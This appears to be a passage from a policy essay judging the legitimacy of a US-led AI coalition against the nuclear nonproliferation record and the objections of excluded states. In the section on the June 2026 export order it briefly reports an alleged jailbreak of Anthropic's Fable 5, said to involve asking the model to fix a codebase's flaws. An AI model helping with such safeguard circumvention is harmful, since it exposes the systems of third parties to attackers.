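India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London, and their meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The group is the closest nuclear parallel to Amodei's coalition. Its members agree on guidelines for exporting nuclear material and technology and apply them through their own laws. A country outside the group has no vote on the guidelines but must meet them to buy a reactor from any member. Since 1992, buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status have generally had to put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection.

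The group has a better claim to set such conditions than a chip coalition would, because Article III of the NPT already forbids members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment without inspections. Nearly every customer had accepted that principle by joining the treaty. The group filled in the details, though it sometimes went further than the treaty. Many developing countries objected that it was restricting the trade Article IV had promised them. No comparable treaty on AI exists, so a coalition would have to set the principle as well as the details.

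In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India. The United States wanted closer relations with India and pressed the other members to allow civilian nuclear trade, although India had not joined the NPT and would keep its military plants closed to inspectors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected at first but eventually agreed. India promised to maintain its moratorium on nuclear tests, separate its civilian plants from its military ones, and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors.

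The waiver gave inspectors access to more Indian reactors and let India buy fuel to generate electricity for a growing population. But it also gave a state that had rejected the treaty the main benefit of joining, without requiring it to give up its weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. Tannenwald reports that states without nuclear weapons see India and Israel as favoured, while Iran, which did join, faces harsh treatment for trying to do roughly what they did. Outsiders could conclude that a state can gain by refusing the treaty and becoming useful to Washington.

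The Nuclear Suppliers Group was set up in response to India's nuclear test, but later exempted India from its export rules for reasons that had little to do with proliferation. This counts against the group on Buchanan and Keohane's test of institutional integrity. An AI coalition would be similarly tempted to relax its terms for a country with critical minerals or a useful location. If it did, governments that had met the full terms would have reason to think its safety justification was a pretext.

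India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. The group decides by consensus, and China has led the opposition, insisting that countries join the NPT first.

### How much did the treaty prevent?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that by the 1970s an American president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa gave up its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

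Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline, though, because he gave it as a warning while arguing for a nuclear test ban, and many countries may never have wanted the bomb. The record of states under inspection also makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it next to buildings they had visited.

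To separate the treaty's effect from its members' intentions, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu matched members with non-members that had similar characteristics, including a similar estimated likelihood of ratifying. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a similar non-member. If these estimates are right, membership cuts the yearly chance to about a sixth.

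CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but explains why it cannot settle the question. Some states had no interest in the bomb when they joined, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted the bomb and joined reluctantly, and inspections or the threat of sanctions then held them back. In others, the government changed after joining and found the treaty hard to leave. A state that secretly wants the bomb will try to look like one that doesn't, so no statistical model can perfectly match states by their intentions. Of 13 earlier studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The estimate is still meaningful evidence, because Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that hidden differences between states would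 have to be large to reverse the result.

A rival explanation mainly credits American power. Bell et al. (2023) list the sanctions that deterred some states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, the leverage gained by supplying civilian reactors, and the deals that constrained other states. A roundtable from ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, discusses Nicholas Miller's argument that the threat of American sanctions worked mostly unseen, because governments that expected to be punished never started programmes. If that is right, the record suggests that a coalition's ability to withhold benefits matters more than how many states sign a treaty. But Bell et al. also credit American support for international institutions and American cooperation with the Soviet Union, its main rival, in building the treaty.

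The treaty's results help to explain why states stay in it despite its unfairness. For a country like Argentina, the most valuable promise in the treaty was probably the one from its neighbour Brazil not to build a bomb if Argentina didn't, rather than the one from the five nuclear powers. Both countries had explored the technology, but they opened their facilities to each other and to the IAEA, and both had joined the NPT by 1998. This gain could count under Raz's test of authority, since each country does better under the common rule than it would alone.

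Security under the treaty is still unequal. Some states have nuclear weapons, and others, such as NATO members, are protected by an ally's. According to Tannenwald, the rest must rely on norms, law and morality.

### The promise to disarm

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on whether international law allows nuclear weapons. The judges split on parts of that question but held unanimously that Article VI gives states a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and to conclude them. The opinion was not binding. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, later sued nuclear powers for failing in this duty. The court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether those powers had failed.

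The nuclear powers can point to a fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But Washington and Moscow negotiated most of the cuts between themselves, China's arsenal is growing, and all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty are modernising their weapons. In 2000 the five accepted 13 practical steps towards disarmament, but at the 2005 review conference the United States and others refused to reaffirm them. Scheinman (2021) notes that some members see the slow progress as bad faith, while others see it as a result of relations between the great powers. The second reading is fair for periods when Russia was the obstacle, though it doesn't explain why the United States has left the test ban unratified since 1999.

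In July 2017, 122 countries without nuclear weapons voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members and took effect in 2021. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 states behind it. None of the nine nuclear powers has joined, and neither have the allies they protect. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said that they would never join and that the treaty did not change their legal obligations. They were right about the law, because under the consent standard a treaty binds only the states that accept it. They could hardly object if Brazil gave the same answer to an AI coalition's rules.

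*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that the ban treaty's members ended their first review conference in late 2026 with an agreed statement. Agreement is easier when nuclear-armed states are absent, and the declaration will not remove any warheads.

### The failed conference of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Only four of the eleven conferences have produced a substantive one, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying.

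The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May, after four weeks, with a third failure in a row. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main dispute was over a statement in the draft that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats who spoke anonymously, the American delegation insisted on keeping the statement, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected because the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the document forward. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

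Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the missing final document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) also plays down the failure, arguing that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and that these conferences should not focus on it. The treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document, and most delegations said they supported the treaty. But these conferences are the only regular forum where states without nuclear weapons can hold the five nuclear-weapon states to account, and in practice any one of the five can block agreement on a text that criticizes them.

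### Iran under the treaty

Iran belongs to the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and owes the IAEA full access. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Both countries attacked Iran again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Israel has never joined the treaty, and the United States is one of the treaty's three official custodians.

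Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the first strikes. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had also not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, but that it remained committed to its inspection duties (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

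Iran remains a member of the treaty but is not fulfilling its main duty as one, and its politicians are now debating whether to leave. In September a member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that membership had brought Iran only harm. A member of parliament's national security committee replied that Iran would not leave, on instructions from higher officials, according to an Egyptian report, Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He thought that a country should withdraw only once it had a weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could do harm. In mid-November another senior legislator still called withdrawal a "serious national demand" on Iranian state television (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

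Neither Iran's conduct nor the attacks on it have helped the treaty. Western governments have good grounds to worry about the missing uranium, and Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors long before anyone bombed it. But other members can see that North Korea left the treaty, built the bomb and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and was attacked twice. A government that opens its sites to inspectors also reveals their locations to its enemies. If an AI coalition asked foreign states to declare their largest data centres, those states would ask what protection they would get for doing so, and would have a reason to refuse if they got none.

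### What carries over to AI

In his reply to Amodei, Ryan draws on the nuclear record to argue for institutions that include rivals as well as friends. The record supports him on membership, since Washington and Moscow wrote the treaty together during the Cold War, but less on verification. The NPT never required the superpowers to inspect each other, which they did later under separate bilateral treaties. The inspectors Ryan admires mostly check countries that were never in the nuclear arms race. An AI inspection system on that model would cover data centres in Kenya and Brazil but not American and Chinese laboratories.

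AI would also be technically harder to inspect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are physical, and a bomb needs several kilograms of either, so inspectors can weigh the material, seal containers and film storerooms. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses too much electricity to hide easily. But from the chips alone, inspectors could tell only that a country was able to train a dangerous model. To know whether it had, they would need to see what the chips were running, and companies would worry about their trade secrets. Once training is over, the model is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes, and no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Inspectors quickly lost track even of Iran's uranium, which is stored in metal cylinders.

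Ryan concedes that verification in such fields is hard. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He takes the difficulty as a reason to start early. It may also be a reason to begin with what inspectors can count, such as chips and power consumption, and to leave judgements about models to the testing that Amodei proposes.

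Because private companies build frontier AI, fairness between companies would be part of any bargain, as it was for civilian nuclear power. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their secrets while American firms escaped both. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspectors as well. Amodei's plan does better than the NPT here because its mandatory tests would apply to American companies, including his own. Outsiders asked to accept the same tests could not object that the rule applied only to them, though they could still make that objection to the coalition's chip controls.

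The largest difference concerns civilian use. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to about 4.5%, and a bomb normally needs about 90%, so Article IV could promise peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up weapons. But the same plants can enrich uranium to either level. The United States has asked some partners to give up enrichment entirely, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to do so in exchange for nuclear cooperation. South Korea found the same demand deeply unfair because the United States allowed Japan to enrich. Tannenwald writes that to many states it looks as if those inside are "pulling up the drawbridge behind them".

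The line between civilian and weapons uses is harder to draw for AI than for nuclear technology. A model that can design a new drug may also help someone design a pathogen if a user removes its safeguards. Most states that joined the NPT gave up a weapon they had no use for, but giving up frontier AI would mean giving up tools that their hospitals, schools and companies want. A coalition could reasonably ask them not to release untested models, because they would lose little and would protect their neighbours, as Brazil's promise not to build nuclear weapons protects Argentina. It would have to offer far more than the NPT did before it could reasonably ask them to accept a fixed list of countries allowed to build the best models.

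Such a list would also go out of date. The 1967 cut-off has lasted because the basic requirements for a bomb have hardly changed. The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so a line that separated five developers from the rest in 2027 might separate nobody a few years later, unless the coalition kept moving it. Each move would be a new decision about who may have the technology, and the excluded countries would want to know who made it.

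## What do excluded states object to?

Many governments outside the coalition stated their objections during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. The speakers were discussing AI rules in general rather than Amodei's plan, so some of their objections apply to his coalition better than others do.

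### No part in making the rules

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called AI "a technology that will affect every State" and concluded that every state should have an opportunity to shape the rules for it. This is a modest version of the all-affected principle, because an opportunity to shape a rule is less than a vote on it.

Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, also asked for Africa to have a stake in the rules, but tied the request to the continent's critical minerals. He wants African countries to process more of these themselves. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, likewise linked AI to cobalt. Their argument seems to be that countries that supply the AI industry should help to govern it. This gives South Africa bargaining power, because a coalition would struggle without minerals, but it doesn't help Barbados, which has no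 cobalt and could still be offered poor terms.

Two networks of civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the complaint more sharply in July, declaring that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy". In their joint statement to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2026), they say that American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water without a voice in how the industry develops. The groups want publicly owned computing power and a rule borrowed from climate agreements, under which all countries share a duty but rich ones owe more. Unlike Beijing, they blame Chinese companies as well as American ones. Much of their case concerns how benefits and burdens are shared, which on Buchanan and Keohane's account is usually a reason to reform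 an institution rather than reject its authority.

The best reply to Mottley is that some rules can't wait. The UN's 193 members might need years to agree on a test for dangerous models, and nobody can recall such a model once it is public. A small group could set a provisional limit now and let the other countries revise it. That would satisfy Mottley only if they could do so soon and their revisions could change the result. At Bretton Woods, the countries that wrote the first draft kept most of what they wanted. Urgency would not justify settling trade rules this way.

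### Safety as gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told a Security Council meeting on AI that his government takes seriously the calls to slow frontier AI. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", with a few countries or companies controlling access to the technology. Pakistan has faced a similar barrier before, when it failed to get the exemption from nuclear export rules that India received.

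Whether slowing AI amounts to gatekeeping depends on who has to slow down. Suppose an American lab is two years ahead of a Pakistani company. If the lab pauses for testing and the company can still buy chips, the company catches up a little. If the coalition also stops selling it chips, the gap may stay the same or grow. Amodei's plan includes tests that would slow American labs too, and chip controls that would not.

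Gatekeeping can be acceptable. Few people object to a pharmacist keeping morphine behind the counter, as long as any patient with a prescription can get it. The coalition could defend a similar arrangement if it published its conditions for access and applied them to everyone.

Access to the most advanced models has not worked that way so far. Before June 2026, Anthropic let selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including some in healthcare, power and water, use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The European Union was still seeking access to study the model. Anthropic had a good reason to be selective, since attackers could also use the tool to find flaws. But a hospital in a country it had not chosen faced the same attackers without the tool.

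In the same week in September, Finland and Norway, both members of Pax Silica, launched an appeal for the control of frontier AI that comes closer to what Dar asked for. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported it. The appeal calls for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and it suggests exploring an international institution. None of these measures would require anyone to withhold chips. Developing countries might still worry about who would run the evaluations, but they could accept the tests without accepting a lower place in the market.

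### Blocs drawn by ideology

China objects to the coalition's exclusivity. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, the day after ten governments signed it, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China regards AI as the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines in this field or form closed and exclusive circles (Yicai, 2026). The ministry had used similar language in July, when it opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade" (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026).

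In August, China responded to the State Department's draft letter on choosing sides, which warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Spokesperson Lin Jian said every country has the right to choose its partners according to its own conditions and needs. In a fuller version of his reply in Wallstreetcn (2026), Lin also asked for respect for countries' digital sovereignty, an idea that Helberg, the head of Pax Silica, had called backward.

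The charge of drawing ideological lines fits Amodei's plan, which would begin with democracies, better than it fits the San Francisco Declaration. V-Dem rates four of the Declaration's ten signatories as autocracies. The ten share a useful place in the supply chain and a willingness to work with Washington. Lin's principle that every country may choose its partners also undercuts Mao's complaint, because it allows ten countries to choose one another. But the same principle is a strong objection to the draft letter, under which a country could lose one partner for choosing the other.

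China has also used methods that it criticises. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This closely resembled the American rule on foreign goods made with American technology. Beijing suspended the measure a month later, during a trade truce with Washington. The episode makes China less credible when it objects to extending one country's law into others, but countries such as Malaysia could raise the same objection without being inconsistent.

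Science and Technology Daily made a better argument in its Chinese-language commentary on the declaration. It said that participation in AI governance should not be a privilege that a few countries grant, and that the more capable a country is, the more it should provide technology others can rely on, instead of using its lead to hold back their development. The commentary cites a September report by the think tank CSIS, which found that many middle powers were taking part in several AI bodies without choosing a side. A demand for exclusive loyalty would hurt those countries most, because they gain from having two suppliers.

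A project in Panama shows how a coalition's rules could affect countries that never joined it. The US embassy there has presented a pilot platform that would check the origin, custody and compliance of cargo for AI infrastructure, including chips and critical minerals. Washington said the project was still under evaluation. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports China's objection that such groupings hold back Latin America and the rest of the Global South. Panama belongs to Pax Silica and is free to run its ports as it likes, but if it put the platform into general use, a Brazilian exporter shipping through Panama might have to satisfy checks that Brazil had no part in designing.

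### The right to build one's own AI

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation has a right to shape its AI through "its own models and deployment strategies". This resembles India's old argument against the NPT, that a few states should not decide who may have a technology. But this time India belongs to the American group, and its position conflicts with Helberg's attack on digital sovereignty.

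A right to build can mean that others must not interfere, or that they must help. Jaishankar asked mainly for non-interference. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for help through technology transfer, training and affordable access. Suminwa also backed a proposed fund to help countries build AI capacity and warned that the digital divide must not become "an intelligence divide".

Coalition members may have no duty to sell chips to other countries, but if they all refuse, those countries' freedom to build large models would mean very little. Their better argument for restrictions is that no country's sovereignty gives it the right to release a model that could start an epidemic in a neighboring country. This limit would leave India free to build nearly everything its companies want, such as models for its many languages or for its farmers, and it would apply equally to American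 labs.

Nigeria objects to putting AI's dangers first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice-President Kashim Shettima said in a speech he delivered for President Bola Tinubu. Shettima acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but he expected it to transform healthcare, education and farming. Nigeria still has reason to care about the dangers because, as Ryan pointed out, many developing countries are poorly prepared for an attack.

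But Nigeria also has more to lose from delay. It has roughly four doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with about thirty in Britain. If safety tests delay a good medical model by six months, British patients lose a convenience, but some Nigerian patients may lose the only expert advice they would have had. Nigerian and British ministers could therefore agree on the size of the risk and still reasonably want different rules. Amodei's tests would have to take the harm from delay into account, perhaps by handling medical uses quickly. Pax Silica's emphasis on growth might suit Nigeria better, although Nigeria is not a member.

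### Self-interest presented as principle

China's president, Xi Jinping, objected at a conference in Shanghai in July to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). In September, after American AI companies had described China's AI as a threat, China's foreign ministry said such "threat narratives" only disrupt global governance (CCTV, 2026). Some people in member states make a similar charge. GABRIELA, an alliance of Filipino women's organisations, says the United States is turning the Philippines into a militarised industrial enclave "under the guise of economic security". *How Trump's Pax Silica AI Hub Deal Could Impact Indigenous Peoples* (Giella, 2026) reports both this criticism and the State Department's account that members protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence or control".

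American policy has given critics some evidence. The November chip rule, for example, exempts American-owned buyers, while an Indonesian company with equally good security needs a licence. The exemption has a security argument, because an American parent company is subject to American courts, but it also favours American business. In January the US government began considering sales of some advanced chips to China, the country whose access Washington describes as the main danger.

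A rule can be right even if its supporters back it out of self-interest. A careful dairy may support hygiene laws because they will ruin its dirtier competitors, and the laws may still keep people healthy. When American government testers reported weak safeguards in a DeepSeek model, China's foreign ministry called the concern a threat narrative, but that did not show that the testers were wrong. China could answer them better by letting independent researchers repeat the test.

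Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the facts. A government that relies on secret evidence is asking outsiders to trust it, and they have less reason to do so if its companies gain from the restriction. Outsiders can also look at whether the proposers accept a rule when it hurts their own interests. Amodei's plan for mandatory tests does well here, since the tests could stop Anthropic's own releases. The day after he published it, the US government blocked Anthropic's newest models, though not by the process he had in mind.

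### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, days after releasing two models called Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export control directive that cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

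The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The company said the method mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor flaws, all previously known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. This account comes from a company with a great deal to lose, but the government had given it no written evidence to rebut.

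Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that this order fell short. Its complaint was mainly about procedure, and a foreign government's might have been too.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. By the next day, European politicians were calling it a reality check and asking for more investment in European technology, Euronews (2026) reported. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names Gabriel Attal, of the French president's party, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who agree with him on little else, among those who called for "sovereign AI", meaning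 models that European countries would control themselves.

The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. He also saw the order as further evidence that Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Some Europeans had long feared that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI, and Fortune (2026) judged that it had now effectively used one. A week later, Fortune suggested that the real target may have been Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and that European customers were collateral damage.

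The G7 summit opened in Évian three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised the problem with American officials, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. At lunch that Wednesday, Amodei argued for a US-led coalition. Everyone at the table knew that the US government had just made his company withdraw its best models from the allies he wanted to bring together.

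On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune described, citing Bloomberg. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that users worldwide could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. According to Fortune, Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks with the company ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Axios could not establish what Anthropic had changed to satisfy them (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had meanwhile also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted customers.

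The order treated a British hospital and a hostile intelligence service alike, because neither was American. Membership of Pax Silica made no difference, although Britain and Japan had been in it since its launch. Still, a government that has found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model can't always give notice, and an 18-day interruption is worth accepting if the danger is real. Anthropic also couldn't check nationality, so in practice foreigners were no worse off than Americans.

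Amodei could cite the episode in support of his coalition. The allies had nothing to appeal to because no agreement governed their access, and a coalition could write one. That is fair, but the US government acted under its own export law, so an agreement would help only if it limited how Washington used that law against members. The trusted-partner scheme would not do this by itself, since a government that decides whom to trust can change its mind. Countries outside the coalition would be even more exposed. A country could reasonably fear depending on the coalition's models even if it believed everything the coalition's leaders said about safety.

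### Members with objections of their own

Being inside Pax Silica tells us surprisingly little about what a government wants. The positions below come mostly from speeches at the UN.

| Government | In Pax Silica? | What it called for in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | No regulation in advance of harm |
| Finland and Norway | Yes | Testing before release, and perhaps an international institution |
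| India | Yes | Each nation's right to develop its own models |
| South Korea | Yes | A global hub so that no country misses AI's basic benefits |
| Barbados | No | Rules that every state can help to shape |
| Nigeria | No | Less emphasis on risk |
| Pakistan | No | Slower frontier AI, without gatekeeping |
| Türkiye | No | A UN convention on AI |

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejects the idea that Finland and Norway are promoting. He told the Assembly that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. His worry about power resembles Pakistan's, but Dar wants the power to slow AI to be shared fairly, while Milei doesn't want anyone to have it.

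This is awkward for Amodei, who would presumably want a democracy like Argentina as a founding member. Milei's position also has a weakness that his speech does not address. If an AI agent operating from Buenos Aires empties bank accounts in Montevideo, limited liability would leave more of the loss with the victims, who had no vote in Argentina's elections. Christiano's limit on the right to refuse seems to apply, because a country that attracts companies by letting its neighbours bear the risk is free riding.

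India accepts a good deal of the coalition's offer but rejects much of its language. Its signatures on both declarations are compatible with the right Jaishankar claimed as long as the declarations impose no binding duties. The signatures would conflict with that right if Washington made exclusive loyalty a condition of access to its chips.

In the Philippines, much of the opposition has taken the form of street protests. Pax Silica's first hub would be a 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila, which was part of the deal the government signed in April. Officials expect up to $70 billion in investment and 200,000 jobs, and hope the country can move beyond the lower-value chip production that it already exports in large volumes. Le (2026), in *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*, describes thousands of people marching in the week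 before a regional summit in November. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, gives a much higher number.

The protesters object to the hub's local effects. At full size it would use 65 to 90 million litres of water a day and up to three gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of three coal-fired power stations. Campaigners say it could displace thousands of farmers and Indigenous Aeta people. Some Aeta say the state agency in charge is already pressing them to leave. Congressman Antonio Tinio says they have a pending claim to the land as their ancestral domain. Protesters also fear being drawn into the conflict between Washington and Beijing. Rosete (2026) reports in *Int'l groups show solidarity to Filipinos vs Pax Silica* that groups abroad, including opponents of mining on Indigenous land, have taken up the cause.

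The agency replies that the site is public land that a 1992 law set aside for development, that foreign investors may only lease it, and that no Indigenous people will lose their homes. It plans to treat and recycle surplus river water, and has awarded a contract for 500 megawatts of solar power, about a sixth of the maximum demand. These are serious answers, but Le has seen a letter in which the agency told a resident that the project will affect the land they occupy. The dispute is mainly between Filipinos and their own government, and the coalition could not settle it by being fairer to other states. But the dispute weakens any claim that Manila's signature shows the consent of the people who will live beside the hub.

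### What the public thinks

Governments and protesters are both unrepresentative in different ways, so surveys are a useful check. In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The figures below are medians across countries, so the share was at least this high in half of them.

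| Whom people trust to regulate AI effectively | Median share across 25 countries |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| The European Union | 53% |
| The United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

These results, from Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), are bad for a coalition that relies on American leadership, and worse for a Chinese alternative. They also lend some support to Jaishankar, since 89% of Indians trusted India to regulate AI. Only 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate it, while 47% did not, so it would be odd to expect Brazilians to trust American regulators more.

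The European Union's lead is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the 25 countries Pew surveyed are EU members, so many respondents were partly judging their own institutions. The EU also had a broad AI law for people to judge, and no frontier lab to rival those of America or China. People may trust a regulator more when it has no leading company of its own to protect. Pew's sample leaves out most of the excluded states and includes only Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa from sub-Saharan Africa. The survey also came a year before the June order, which is unlikely to have raised confidence in Washington.

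Trust in a country is different from trust in an institution it leads, and an institution can change its rules more easily than the United States can change its reputation. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested which features of international organisations make people accept them, using a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world (*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, 2019). They randomly varied what respondents read about an organisation, so a difference in answers between the groups shows the effect of the description.

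The three researchers varied how organisations made decisions and what the decisions achieved. For each, they looked at democratic qualities, such as letting affected people take part; technocratic ones, such as expertise or solving problems; and fairness. All of these affected people's judgements, and neither good results nor a perfect procedure would have been enough on its own for full acceptance. More qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security organisations and, especially, climate ones. An AI coalition would do both economic and security work. If the pattern holds, people would judge its trade in chips on more grounds than its defence against attacks.

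The coalition would also have little control over how people heard about it. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021) describes experiments with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents read praise or criticism of one of five organisations, attributed to different speakers. Messages from national governments and civil-society groups changed opinions more than the organisations' own messages, and criticism had more effect than praise. A coalition that answered its critics mainly with its own publicity would therefore be at a disadvantage. It might gain more from a single statement by Brazil's government, or by the Filipino campaigners, that it had treated them fairly.

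Governments' views are an unreliable guide to their people's. *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and colleagues, 2022) compared public surveys with interviews of leading figures in politics, business, the media and other fields in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. In four of the five countries, these leading figures had more confidence in international organisations than the public did. The gap appeared for all six organisations studied.

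These studies are limited evidence about the coalition because they concern bodies such as the UN and the International Monetary Fund, to which most of the respondents' countries belonged. People might care much more about participation when a body has shut their country out, and less about results they expect to benefit others. The studies also measure sociological legitimacy, or whether people accept a body's authority. A coalition could use them to learn which reforms would win acceptance in Nairobi, but it would still have to show that those reforms gave it a right to rule there.

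## Would a more inclusive body do better?

Under the test of comparative benefit, the coalition's claim to rule weakens if a feasible alternative would serve outsiders significantly better. Governments and researchers have proposed many alternatives, and several are open to countries that Amodei's coalition would leave out.

| Body or plan | Who belongs | Does it include the US and China? | Binding duties by early December 2026 |
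|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all 193 UN members in the Dialogue | Both, in the Dialogue | None |
| WAICO, the organisation China launched | 38 states | China only | None; members are still setting it up |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 22 leaders | Neither | None |
| Paris Call | 6 states and 10 companies | Neither | None |
| US-China incident channel | 2 states | Both | None on safety |
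| Joint AI project of middle powers | Not settled | Neither | Only a proposal |

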